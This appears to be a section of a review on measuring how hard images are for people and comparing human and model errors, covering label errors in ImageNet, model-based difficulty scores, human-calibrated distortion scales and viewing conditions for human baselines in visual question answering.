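*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect for images that models get wrong, using new annotations from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), for which people relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. By those annotations, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong. Only 11% of these 1,892 images were the kind a hard benchmark is meant to contain, with a correct label and a single labelled object that every model failed to name.

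This affects published benchmarks too. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also began with images a model had failed on, but people checked that each one clearly showed a single object. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, found about 10% of its labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

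Removing labelling errors leaves a smaller test set that is still hard. Guo started with 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified. Another 36 models scored 22% on these images. According to two independent relabellings, 444 of the images showed only the labelled class, and the same 36 models scored 44% on those.

Viewing-time data can help identify wrong labels without a separate study. As people get more time to look at a hard but correctly labelled image, more of them should choose its label. If the label is wrong, more of them should agree on a different answer. The table gives hypothetical examples.

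| Official label | Correct at 50 ms | Correct at 10 s | Other answers at 10 s | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 20% | 95% | Few | Hard image |
| Vase | 3% | 2% | Nearly all "mug" | Wrong label |
| Lamp | 45% | 50% | Nearly all "pillow" | Two objects in the picture |
| Whistle | 4% | 15% | Scattered | Unrecognisable, or true name not offered |

Unrecognisable images and images whose correct name is missing from the list produce the same pattern. Asking a few people to name the object in their own words can separate the two. Tsipras and colleagues found objects from more than one ImageNet class in over a fifth of the photographs they checked. Models were at least 10 percentage points less accurate on these photographs, but the gap almost disappeared when naming any of the objects counted as correct. Cropping around one object or accepting several answers keeps such images from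 being mistaken for hard ones.

Using AI models to check the labels is cheaper but unreliable. Guo counted a label as wrong when two vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both rejected it. On ImageNet photographs that classifiers had failed on, this method caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, it caught only one of the 14 wrong labels the annotator had found.

### Estimating difficulty without people

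Mayo and colleagues tested whether three measurements from a ResNet-50 could replace viewing times. One is the consistency score, or c-score, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. It is the probability that a network correctly labels an image left out of its training set, averaged over many random training sets, so a low score indicates a hard image.

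Computing the c-score directly takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to estimate it for ImageNet. They also found a substitute that takes less computation, which is how early in training a network learns the image. On CIFAR-10, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the c-score. Mayo and colleagues used a version of it. They trained one network for 90 passes through the data, checked its answer for each image after every pass, and scored the image by the share of answers that were right. An image that the network got right after 60 of the 90 passes would score 0.67.

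Prediction depth is the layer at which a network's answer settles. To measure it, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, found the 30 training images that each layer represented most similarly to a given image and took their most common label as that layer's answer. If the answers at five successive layers are "lamp", "vase", "mug", "mug" and "mug", and the network's final answer is also "mug", the prediction settles at the third layer. Mayo and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier at each stage. The training data included ImageNet's validation set, as it did in their fine-tuning.

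The third measurement is attack size, the smallest adversarial perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Images that took people longer to recognise had lower c-scores, the network's predictions for them settled at later layers, and smaller perturbations changed those predictions.

The three measurements partly overlap. On CIFAR-10, Baldock and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between prediction depth and an estimate of attack size, and images that settled at earlier layers were also learned earlier. Combining the three measurements therefore provides less information than combining three independent ones would.

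The c-score and prediction depth also work poorly on the images that matter most to a benchmark, those the network misclassifies. Both measures were related to viewing time only for images that the network classified correctly. Among misclassified images, c-scores were low whether people found the image easy or hard. Mayo and colleagues' network misclassified 31% of the images.

Together, the three measurements put 47.7% of images into the correct one of three groups, with MVTs of up to 50 ms, 100 to 250 ms, and 10 seconds. This is not the same as accounting for about half of the variance in difficulty, as the paper's introduction puts it. The formula for that quantity is

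share of variance explained = 1 − Σ(dᵢ − d̂ᵢ)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²,

where dᵢ is the measured difficulty of image i, d̂ᵢ is the predicted difficulty and d̄ is the average. A program that gives every image the same prediction explains none of the variance, however many images it puts in the right group.

Model-based scores can also help find wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10's training images. Over 95% of the images that ranked lowest by learning speed had these random labels. Real labelling errors are usually more plausible than random ones, so they should be harder to find. Correctly labelled but rare images also rank low, so a person should check an image before discarding it.

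### Predicting human errors from a robust network

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) found a better predictor of how easy an image is for people, the logit that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gives the correct class. A logit is the raw score a network computes for a class before turning its scores into probabilities.

In one experiment, 62 people viewed animal photographs from a set of 2,400 for 17 ms each, with no mask, and chose among 16 kinds of animal, such as frog, bear and antelope. They were right 75% of the time on unaltered images, and more often when a neural network gave the correct class a high score.

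The score predicted whether individual answers were right with an AUC of 0.72. AUC here means the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, not the area under the accuracy curve used for adversarial attacks. It is the probability that the image behind a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than the image behind a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

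Even perfect knowledge of an image's difficulty would not give an AUC of 1, because some people recognise an image that others miss. For example, if people recognise half of the images 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, predictions based on these exact rates would have an AUC of only 0.70. An AUC of 0.72 may therefore be close to the limit or well below it, depending on how much the images differ in difficulty. A useful comparison would be to split the participants in half and use one half's accuracy on each image to predict the other half's answers.

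On the same task, the logit predicted human errors better than the c-score, prediction depth and attack size combined, and adding those three to the logit did not improve the predictions. Adversarial training made the logit a much better predictor, but did not improve predictions from the c-score or prediction depth. The network's accuracy mattered less, since versions from early in adversarial training classified images less accurately but still predicted human errors well.

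Talbot and colleagues also altered images to raise the correct-class score, which increased people's accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Alterations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Changing an image to raise its score therefore also makes it easier for people to classify, which a correlation between score and difficulty would not show on its own.

However, the logit can't be computed without the correct label, so a mislabelled image will look hard. Talbot and colleagues also compared the logit with accuracy after a single brief flash, not with viewing-time thresholds, and used only animals from ImageNet. Anyone using it on household objects or X-rays should first check it against human answers for a few hundred of those images.

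### When a model can help set the difficulty

Using a model to decide which test images are hard can make the test circular. If "hard" means that a ResNet-50 gives the correct class a low score, that ResNet-50 will do badly on hard images by definition. Similar networks will probably do badly too, because they make many of the same errors. A very different model might score higher just because its weaknesses are different. Such a test also can't show that human difficulty predicts model failure, because the model's weaknesses determine which images count as hard.

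Adversarial training does not remove this problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. On images designed to make a network disagree with another, its answers matched people's at chance (49–51% of the time). People's answers matched the majority answer of other participants 85–87% of the time. These images were extreme cases, but searching for the images one network finds hardest could also turn up that network's peculiarities.

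Other model-based measures can differ widely from human difficulty. In CIFAR-10H, the time Butkus and colleagues' recurrent networks spent on an image correlated at only 0.156 with the entropy of people's labels.

Using a model to find candidate images is much safer, as long as people then measure how hard those images are. Suppose 400 of 4,000 candidates are hard for people, and a network flags 1,000 candidates, including 250 of the hard ones. At $3 per image, measuring the flagged images costs $3,000. Finding 250 hard images at random would take about 2,500 measurements and cost $7,500.

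The network has missed 150 hard images, perhaps the ones that are hard for people but easy for networks. If the test leaves them out, models will look worse on hard images than they are. To correct for this, the researchers can also measure a random 300 of the 3,000 unflagged images, for another $900. They should find about 15 hard ones. Each represents ten hard images in the unflagged set, so it should count ten times as much as a flagged image when they calculate a model's accuracy on hard images.

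Researchers can also reasonably use a network's scores without measuring human difficulty for every image, for example to track how the difficulty of a large collection changes as it grows. They should first check the scores against human data for the same kind of image, and should not use the resulting difficulty levels to evaluate that network or closely related ones.

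## Placing different distortions on one human scale

Many robustness tests add blur, noise or other distortions to clear photographs at numbered levels of severity. The levels rank the images within each distortion, but level 3 of blur and level 3 of noise may not be equally hard. If people recognise 90% of the blurred images and 50% of the noisy ones at level 3, averaging a model's scores at that level mixes an easy task with a hard one. A model may also look weak on noise only because the noisy images are harder.

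### Why severity levels don't match

ImageNet-C, the best-known test of robustness to image distortions, applies each distortion to ImageNet photographs at five preset levels of severity. The usual score is a model's error rate divided by that of a baseline model, so the scale depends on the baseline's weaknesses.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, the light, moderate and high levels order images only within one type of distortion. The levels in *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for detecting AI-generated images, are settings of each operation and don't represent equal perceptual steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used two automatic measures of similarity between the clean and damaged images to try to match levels, but its own level-5 distortions were still often harsher than the standard level-5 ones.

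Human judgements help only if they measure how well people recognise the object. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the distortion often hides the object, but it did not measure how often people could still recognise it. In *DistortBench* (2026), people's average ratings of image quality fell steadily from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5. But a banana can be easy to recognise in a photograph that looks terrible, so quality ratings can't replace recognition accuracy.

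### Scoring a distortion by its effect on people

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens, Luo and Mok scored each distortion by how much it lowered human accuracy. They used the human answers from 14 of the 17 image sets in modelvshuman, which gave them 65 distorted conditions, each a single level of one distortion.

They first converted each person's accuracy a in each condition to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)). Accuracies on clear images bunch together just below 100%, and the logit spreads them into a roughly bell-shaped distribution. They then computed an effect size called Glass's Δ:

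Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images.

Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images is 0.5. The logits are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so Δ = (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1. The distortion lowered people's performance by about three standard deviations. Dividing by the spread on undistorted images gives every condition the same unit. If we divided by each condition's own spread, a distortion that affected some people much more than others would seem milder than it was.

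The real baseline had a mean logit of 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and a standard deviation of 0.28. The table converts some accuracies to Δ using these values.

| Human accuracy | Logit | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 2.14 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | −2.7 |
| 70% | 0.85 | −4.6 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 25% | −1.10 | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (chance among 16 answers) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

Δ is human accuracy in different units, and because all conditions share the same baseline, it ranks them exactly as the mean logit does. It can therefore be used to match distortions that look nothing alike. For example, one level each of blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, and a jumbling effect called Eidolon reduced human performance by similar amounts.

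Finally, the researchers grouped the scores with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents them as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters and estimates the centre, width and size of each. Four clusters scored best on two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity. In order of increasing difficulty, the clusters are called reference, near, far and extreme. The reference group contains undistorted images and some very mildly distorted ones.

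### Difficulty and human errors

The difficulty groups also help predict which mistakes people make. The researchers compared people's mix of wrong labels for each pair of conditions, using a version of class-level error similarity. Errors were 0.60 standard deviations more similar for conditions in the same difficulty group than for conditions in different groups. They were also more similar for conditions with the same type of distortion than for those with different types, but only by 0.16 standard deviations.

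Part of the difficulty effect may come from how the measure is calculated. The usual version adds half an error to each of the 16 possible labels to avoid zeros, which adds eight errors for every true category. In the contrast experiment, for example, each of four people saw about ten images per category at each level. If they were 80% accurate, they made only about eight real errors per category in total, so the added errors would make up half of the profile. This would make any two mild distortions look somewhat alike. The researchers acknowledge that small numbers of errors may explain some of the similarity among mild distortions. Comparing conditions after drawing the same number of errors from each would show how much of the similarity they explain.

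Agreement between people also changes with difficulty. In the near group, κ between people was fairly similar for all distortions, probably because mild distortion makes the same borderline images unrecognisable to everyone. κ varied more in the far group. Under very low contrast, people still tended to fail on the same images but rarely gave the same wrong answer.

The extreme group contains the 11 of 65 conditions in which people did no better than chance. People who can't see the object have to guess, so their errors share almost no pattern that a model could match. Dividing by near-zero human agreement would also exaggerate small differences between models. The researchers therefore left these conditions out of the model comparison.

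The 20% accuracy cutoff that Geirhos and colleagues used in modelvshuman is stricter. It removes 20 of the 65 conditions, including all 11 at chance. Under the less strict rule, the other nine are eligible for the far group, even though people can barely recognise the images, such as those at 3% contrast. Both rules make sense for comparing errors, but a study of accuracy alone might keep such images, because a model that recognises what people can't may be useful.

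### Which models err most like people

The researchers compared 31 models with people. They chose one near and one far condition for each distortion where they could, and computed

alignment ratio = model-human agreement / human-human agreement,

where agreement is the average of κ and misclassification agreement. As in Brain-Score, a ratio of 1 is the human level.

In the near group, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had significantly higher ratios than vision transformers. In the far group, vision transformers had the higher ratios. (These results match the paper's abstract and results section, but its introduction reverses them.) VLMs were the most consistent, doing about as well as convolutional networks under mild distortion and about as well as transformers under strong distortion.

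No model's overall ratio reached the human level in either group. Under mild distortion, several models' choices of wrong labels were close to people's, but the models still failed on different images than people did.

Convolutional networks fell furthest behind under strong blur and strong noise, where their κ with people was close to zero. This agrees with a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which found that the errors of three convolutional networks diverged from people's as the images became more distorted. Averaging over all levels would hide the reversal.

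Differences in accuracy could produce some of the reversal, because the maximum possible κ is lower when two observers are not equally accurate. If people and a convolutional network are both 80% accurate under mild distortion and a transformer is 92% accurate, the convolutional network's κ with people could be as high as 1, but the transformer's could be at most 0.52. If people and the transformer are both 40% accurate under strong distortion and the convolutional network is 10% accurate, the maximum is 1 for the transformer and 0.29 for the convolutional network. Dividing by human-human agreement doesn't correct for these different limits.

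Accuracy is unlikely to explain everything, because convolutional networks also had very low misclassification agreement with people under strong distortion, and that measure uses only images that both the network and the person got wrong. A stronger test would compare convolutional networks and transformers that are equally accurate in the same condition.

The families differ in training data as well as design. Nearly all the image-only models were trained on ImageNet, while the VLMs were trained on far larger collections of images and text. The researchers counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. In the convolutional group, 12 of the 13 networks are versions of three designs, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Versions of one design tend to make similar errors, so the significance tests, which treat each model as independent evidence, make the ranking look more certain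 than it is.

### How far to trust the scale

Most conditions had only four viewers. If people vary as much on distorted images as on clear ones, the mean logit of four people has a standard error of 0.28/√4 = 0.14, or half a unit of Δ. That is small compared with the distance from clear images to chance, but large enough to move a condition across a boundary between groups. The condition labelled zero-noise also differed significantly from the undistorted baseline. Either the four people who saw those images were unusual, or the images differed in some other way, such as contrast.

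The unit of the scale depends on how many images each person saw. In the contrast experiment, each person saw 1,280 images spread over eight levels, or about 160 per level. At 89% accuracy, sampling error alone can give a logit based on 160 images a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is nearly as large as the baseline's standard deviation of 0.28. If people had seen more images, the baseline would have varied less and every distortion would have had a larger Δ, even though the images were no harder. Researchers should therefore report the mean logits as well as Δ if they want to compare studies.

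The number of possible answers also affects Δ. With two answers instead of 16, people who recognise nothing are still right half the time, so chance would be at −7.6 instead of −17.3. Δ values from the two tasks therefore can't be compared.

The four groups describe this collection of conditions and may not be natural categories of perception. Two of them result partly from the limits of accuracy, because very mild distortions bunch together near the ceiling and unrecognisable images at chance. The far group is more spread out, which the researchers attribute to having few conditions in that range. Adding ten more levels of blur could move the boundaries between groups. Plotting each model's agreement against Δ would make these boundaries unnecessary.

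All the human answers come from one benchmark and one exposure time. The VLMs are versions of two early models, CLIP and BLIP, so the rankings may not hold for the conversational VLMs of 2026. Testing those models on the same images would require no new human data.

### Requiring models to tolerate what people tolerate

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used human data to set a requirement for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

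They measured the size of a change with an automatic measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information a viewer could extract from the original image is still available in the damaged one. The visual change is

v = 1 − VIF,

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that all the information is gone. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, also count as 0. The setting of a distortion is a poor substitute for v, since the same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one.

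To measure how much change people tolerate, an experiment showed about 2,000 online participants images for 200 ms each, followed by a noise mask, and asked whether each one contained a car. For each distortion, the accuracy limit is the value of v at which participants' accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original images. The consistency limit is the value of v at which they began to change their answers. The table shows some of these limits.

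| Distortion | Accuracy limit, ImageNet | Consistency limit, ImageNet | Accuracy limit, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | Not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | Not tested |

A model meets the first requirement if it is at least as accurate on images changed by up to the accuracy limit as on the originals. It meets the second if it keeps its original answers on images changed by up to the consistency limit as often as it does on images with barely visible changes. Engineers can check the second requirement without correct labels, so they can use images collected where the system will operate.

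A network's ranking can differ between the two requirements. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 network ranked second of seven at preserving accuracy but last at preserving its answers.

None of the 13 models met either requirement with 95% confidence, but we can learn little about the models from this because the test was almost impossible to pass. ResNet-50 was 99.53% accurate on the original images and 99.08% accurate on the noisy ones. Given the uncertainty Hu and colleagues calculated, it would have needed to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would be over 100%. A workable test would allow a small loss in accuracy, such as one point, and use enough images to detect a larger loss.

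The drops in accuracy are more informative than the verdicts, though they can also mislead. Contrast changes lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. If one test image in ten showed a car, as in CIFAR-10 overall, a program that always answered "not a car" would score 90%. The network could therefore have been missing most of the cars. Reporting accuracy separately for images with and without cars would show whether it was.

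The human limits depend on how much data the researchers collect. Suppose people are 95% accurate on the original images. With 250 answers at a given level of change, their accuracy must fall below about 93% before the drop is significant, but with 50 answers it must fall below about 90%. A smaller study will therefore tend to find that people tolerate larger changes, and models will have to tolerate larger changes to match them. Choosing the largest acceptable drop in advance, say five points, would remove this effect.

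### Measuring the whole range of damage

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the pass-or-fail limit with a curve of accuracy against the amount of visual change, v. The area under the curve from v = 0 to v = 1 is a model's average accuracy with all values of v weighted equally. The study compared 21 models with 7,718 online participants on 14 distortions, using 16 categories and a 200 ms exposure.

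Two further scores compare a model's curve with the human one:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under the human curve)

MRSI = (area by which the model leads people) / (area under the model's curve).

HMRI stands for human-relative model robustness index, and MRSI for model robustness superiority index. Suppose the area under the human curve is 0.80. The human curve is above the model's over part of the range, by a total area of 0.12, and below it over the rest, by 0.02. The area under the model's curve is then 0.70, HMRI is 1 − 0.12/0.80 = 0.85, and MRSI is 0.02/0.70 ≈ 0.03. Using two scores keeps better-than-human accuracy at severe damage from masking a weakness at mild damage.

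For Gaussian noise, no model reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, although the best three beat people once v passed 0.85. Three of the 21 models reached 1 for consistency. The gaps between people and models were largest for blur.

Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C leaves out much of the range of v. They divided v into 40 equal steps and counted a step as covered if it had at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the steps for brightness but only 33% for motion blur, and almost all its images with Gaussian noise had a v above 0.5. As a result, one model scored higher than another on ImageNet-C's noisy images but lower over the whole range.

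They then retrained a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images with levels of damage from across the range. Its HMRI rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost. This shows that models can learn to handle the missing levels, but it doesn't show whether they would perform better on a distortion they hadn't trained on.

People's curves did not differ significantly among four kinds of noise, or among five kinds of blur. Researchers might therefore measure people on one distortion from each family and reuse the results for the others, which would cut costs considerably. This would be safer if they first showed that the human curves differ by less than some small amount, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. Models still need to be tested on each distortion, because at severe levels they handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise.

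### Choosing between the approaches

An automatic measure such as v can't put different distortions on one human scale by itself. People began to make more mistakes at a v of 0.48 for colour jitter but not until 0.98 for defocus blur. An image with a v of 0.7 may therefore be hard for people under colour jitter and easy under defocus blur. VIF also doesn't apply to rotation or other changes of shape. Glass's Δ works for any distortion, including sketches and rotated images, but only after people have seen the images.

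| | Glass's Δ | Human-tolerated limits | Accuracy curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models err like people on equally hard distortions? | Do models keep working wherever people do? | How close are models to human accuracy at each amount of damage? |
| Suitable distortions | Any | Noise, blur, colour and similar changes | Noise, blur, colour and similar changes |
| Result | Agreement at each difficulty | Pass or fail, and size of the drop | HMRI and MRSI |
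| Main risk | Few people per condition | Limits that depend on sample size | Equal visual change that isn't equally hard |

The approaches can also rank models differently. A model that recognised every image would satisfy the requirement of Hu and colleagues, but its κ with people would be 0. The requirement and the curves are better suited to engineers who need a system to work when visibility is poor. Agreement at matched difficulty is more useful for testing whether human errors can predict a model's.

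Researchers who distort their own images can match the difficulty of different distortions before testing any models. They measure human accuracy at several settings of each distortion, choose a target such as 80%, and find the setting that produces it. For example, if people are 90% accurate at a blur width of 3 pixels and 70% accurate at 5 pixels, linear interpolation between the logits of those accuracies gives 80% at about 4.2 pixels. Researchers should then test new participants to check that accuracy is about equal at the chosen settings, because errors in the first measurements carry over into the settings.

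## Choosing the viewing conditions for the human comparison

The human answers used to put distortions on a common scale came from people who saw each image for 200 ms. If they had looked longer, they would probably have recognised more images, and every model would have compared less well with them. Human accuracy therefore depends on how researchers run the test as well as on the images. In *HumanVQA*, Kang and colleagues measured how large this effect can be.

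### Four human scores for the same questions

They drew 96 items at random from each of ten benchmarks for visual question answering, which involves answering a question about an image. They reduced every item to two answer options, so guessing would succeed half the time. People saw each image either for 80 ms or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. A mask followed every image. In all, 153 people completed 35,136 trials. The table gives results for the 100 people who took the main test online.

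| Condition | Time to view the image | Question first appears | Human accuracy | Models ahead of people, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | No limit | After the image | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | No limit | Before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

Seven of the 20 models therefore score above people under some viewing conditions and below them under others. All seven are fairly weak models, such as LLaVA-1.5-13B, which scored 72.1%. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition.

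The accuracies understate the effect of viewing conditions because they include lucky guesses. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, the share of questions they can really answer is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

By this measure, people could answer 34% of the questions after a glimpse and 62% in guided search, where they knew what to look for and had time to look.

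Another 33 people answered 192 of the items with their original options, about four per question. Their accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower than with two options, mostly because there were fewer lucky guesses. After the same correction for guessing, the share of questions people could answer was similar in both formats. After a glimpse, it was 18% with two options and 21% with the original ones, and in guided search it was 47% and 44%.

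Viewing time affected accuracy more than question order did. When the question came after the image, accuracy was 8.8 points higher with unlimited viewing time than with 80 ms. Showing the question first added 5.2 points with unlimited time but only 1.8 with 80 ms. With no time limit, median viewing times were only 1.8 to 2.7 seconds. People who see the image first also have to remember more of it, because they don't yet know which details will matter.

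The difference in accuracy between a glimpse and guided search ranged from about 7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a caption combines its parts correctly, to 24 on RealWorldQA. Enlarging the images from 2.5 to 6.7 inches wide added only 2.7 points, and masks of 100 and 200 ms gave about the same accuracy. Since every image had a mask, the study doesn't show how accurate people would be without one.

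### What published baselines leave out

Few benchmark papers give enough detail to show which of these conditions their human testing resembled. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers introducing visual question answering benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The audit covered only what the papers reported, so the original experiments may still have been careful.

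Missing details can hide serious weaknesses. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe a claim that a classifier had beaten people at labelling images. The claim was based on a single human annotator.

Kang and colleagues could compare three published human scores with their own. For Winoground, the published score is 89.5%, close to their 87.5% in guided search. For MMVP, the published score is 95.7% and theirs is 82.5%, even though the published scoring was stricter, requiring correct answers to both questions in a pair. For V\*, which asks about small objects in large photographs, the published score is 98.95% and theirs is 60.6%. The scores aren't strictly comparable because they used only 96 items per benchmark and two answer options, but fewer options should have made their version easier.

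### Small details and zooming

The V\* gap probably has more to do with what people could make out on the screen than with time. In a browser window of the median size, the largest images in *HumanVQA* took up about 960 by 640 pixels, or 0.6 million pixels, while V\* images average about 4 million. Shrinking an image that much can make a small object impossible to see, however long people look.

This also affects the comparison with models. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the items that most people missed in guided search. For the eleven strongest VLMs built on language models, 76% of these items came from V\*, RealWorldQA and MME-RealWorld, which together supplied 30% of the test. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from receiving more detail than people did. A model can also receive less detail. PaliGemma, for example, shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels,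 fewer than people had on the larger displays.

One solution is to let both people and models zoom in. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, such as a book title on a packed shelf. For 99% of them, the relevant region fills at most 1% of the image. Nine models scored below 20% when they had to answer from the whole image. With a tool for cropping and enlarging parts of the image, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 16.3% to 56.0%. Its score fell to 12.0% when the researchers replaced the enlarged crops with black squares, so the improvement came from the extra detail.

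People could zoom and pan freely. Three annotators answered each question, and their majority answer was correct 63.0% of the time. The gap between people and the best model is 7 points when both can zoom, but 47 points when only people can.

Even the smaller gap compares one model with a majority vote of three people, so it doesn't establish that a typical person beats the model. At least two annotators were right on 189 questions, and at least one was right on 224, so exactly one was right on 35. The average annotator's accuracy could therefore be between (2 × 189 + 35) / 900 = 46% and (3 × 189 + 35) / 900 = 67%.

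### Which viewers make the same mistakes as a model?

With four human scores for the same items, researchers can also find out which viewing condition produces mistakes most like a model's. For each condition, Kang and colleagues took the majority response of the four to nine people who had seen an item. They then calculated

disagreement ratio = items on which only the model or only the majority is right / number expected by chance.

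The two accuracies determine the expected number of disagreements, as they do for κ, and the ratio of observed to expected disagreements is approximately 1 − κ. A ratio of 0.8 means 20% fewer disagreements than expected by chance.

For example, the dual encoder SigLIP had an accuracy of 59.5%. If its errors were random, it would disagree with the glimpse majority on about 430 of the 960 items. It disagreed on about 370, a ratio of 0.87, which was its lowest in any condition. SigLIP therefore tended to miss the same items that people miss after a glimpse.

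The same was true of the other dual encoders. Five of the six matched the glimpse best, and the sixth matched the cued glimpse. Among the fourteen VLMs built on language models, eight matched guided search best and three matched free viewing. The other three, which were the least accurate, each matched one of the brief conditions best. This fits the difference in design, since a dual encoder processes the image without the question, whereas a language model processes both together.

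But weak models might resemble hurried people simply because both make many mistakes, and every dual encoder was less accurate (57–64%) than every VLM built on a language model (66–94%). Kang and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

They shuffled each model's correct answers among items that people found about equally hard. This preserved the model's accuracy and its tendency to fail on harder items, but removed any further match with people. All the shuffled models resembled people who glimpsed more than people who searched, so low accuracy and a tendency to fail on harder items can produce that pattern by themselves. CoCa was the only dual encoder that was more glimpse-like than its shuffled versions. Nine of the fourteen VLMs built on language models, including all the strongest, were more search-like than their shuffled versions.

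They also paired each of four stronger VLMs with each of four dual encoders and removed items that only the stronger model got right until the two were equally accurate. After this, guided search was the best match for the VLM in only 6 of the 16 pairs and for the dual encoder in none. This procedure also removes many items on which a careful search helps, so it may have erased part of a real difference.

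In a separate check, the models answered without the image to test whether they were guessing from the wording. Their accuracy fell to 49–60%, and their errors no longer resembled those of people in any particular condition.

The difference between VLMs built on language models and dual encoders is more reliable than any single model's result. When Kang and colleagues resampled the items, only five of the 20 models kept the same best match at least 80% of the time. Guided search was the best match for between four and eleven of the fourteen VLMs built on language models, depending on how the researchers handled ties and measured agreement. With the original answer options, the difference between the two kinds of model was about half as large, partly because the dual encoders were guessing. The strongest VLMs seem to err more like people who take their time than accuracy alone predicts, while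 accuracy is enough to explain the results for most dual encoders.

Viewing time can also change which model seems most human. *UIGaze* (2026) compared models' predictions of where people look on app screens and web pages with recordings of where they actually looked. Claude Opus 4.6 matched people best after one second of viewing, and GPT-5.4 did after three and seven seconds. GPT-5.4's correlation with human attention rose from 0.22 at one second to 0.41 at seven.

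Asking a model to imagine the viewing condition can't replace collecting human answers. Kang and colleagues told twelve models how a person had viewed an image (for example, for only 80 ms) and asked them to predict that person's answer. The instructions changed 9–60% of the models' answers, but on average the predictions were further from the real human answers than the models' ordinary answers were. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the four imagined conditions, while people's varied by 14.

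### Should people have to hurry?

The case for limiting people's time rests on a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a person, animal or machine is capable of, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who seem to expect things to fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They still drop their toys, as if they knew nothing about gravity, because they have poor control of their hands.

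Firestone recommends making comparisons fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Showing an image only briefly gives people a machine limit, because a feedforward network processes an image once, while a person with ten seconds can look again and reconsider. If the person does better, the extra time may be the reason. For example, in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with rotated objects, people lost most of their advantage over image classifiers when they had only 40 ms to look.

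Adapting the task can also remove an apparent difference between people and networks. In one experiment, people's accuracy at recognising objects in small crops of photographs fell sharply once the crops shrank past a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. This suggested that networks recognise objects in a different way, but the researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) chose crops by testing a network instead, and its accuracy also fell sharply (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*).

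However, there are good reasons not to limit people's viewing time. Funke and colleagues point out that exposure time has no direct equivalent in a network that keeps no memory from one moment to the next. Such a network gives the same answer however long the image is supposed to last, so researchers can't use it to work out which exposure would be fair. The choice can determine the result, since the classifiers that nearly matched people on rotated objects at 40 ms were far behind them at 150 ms.

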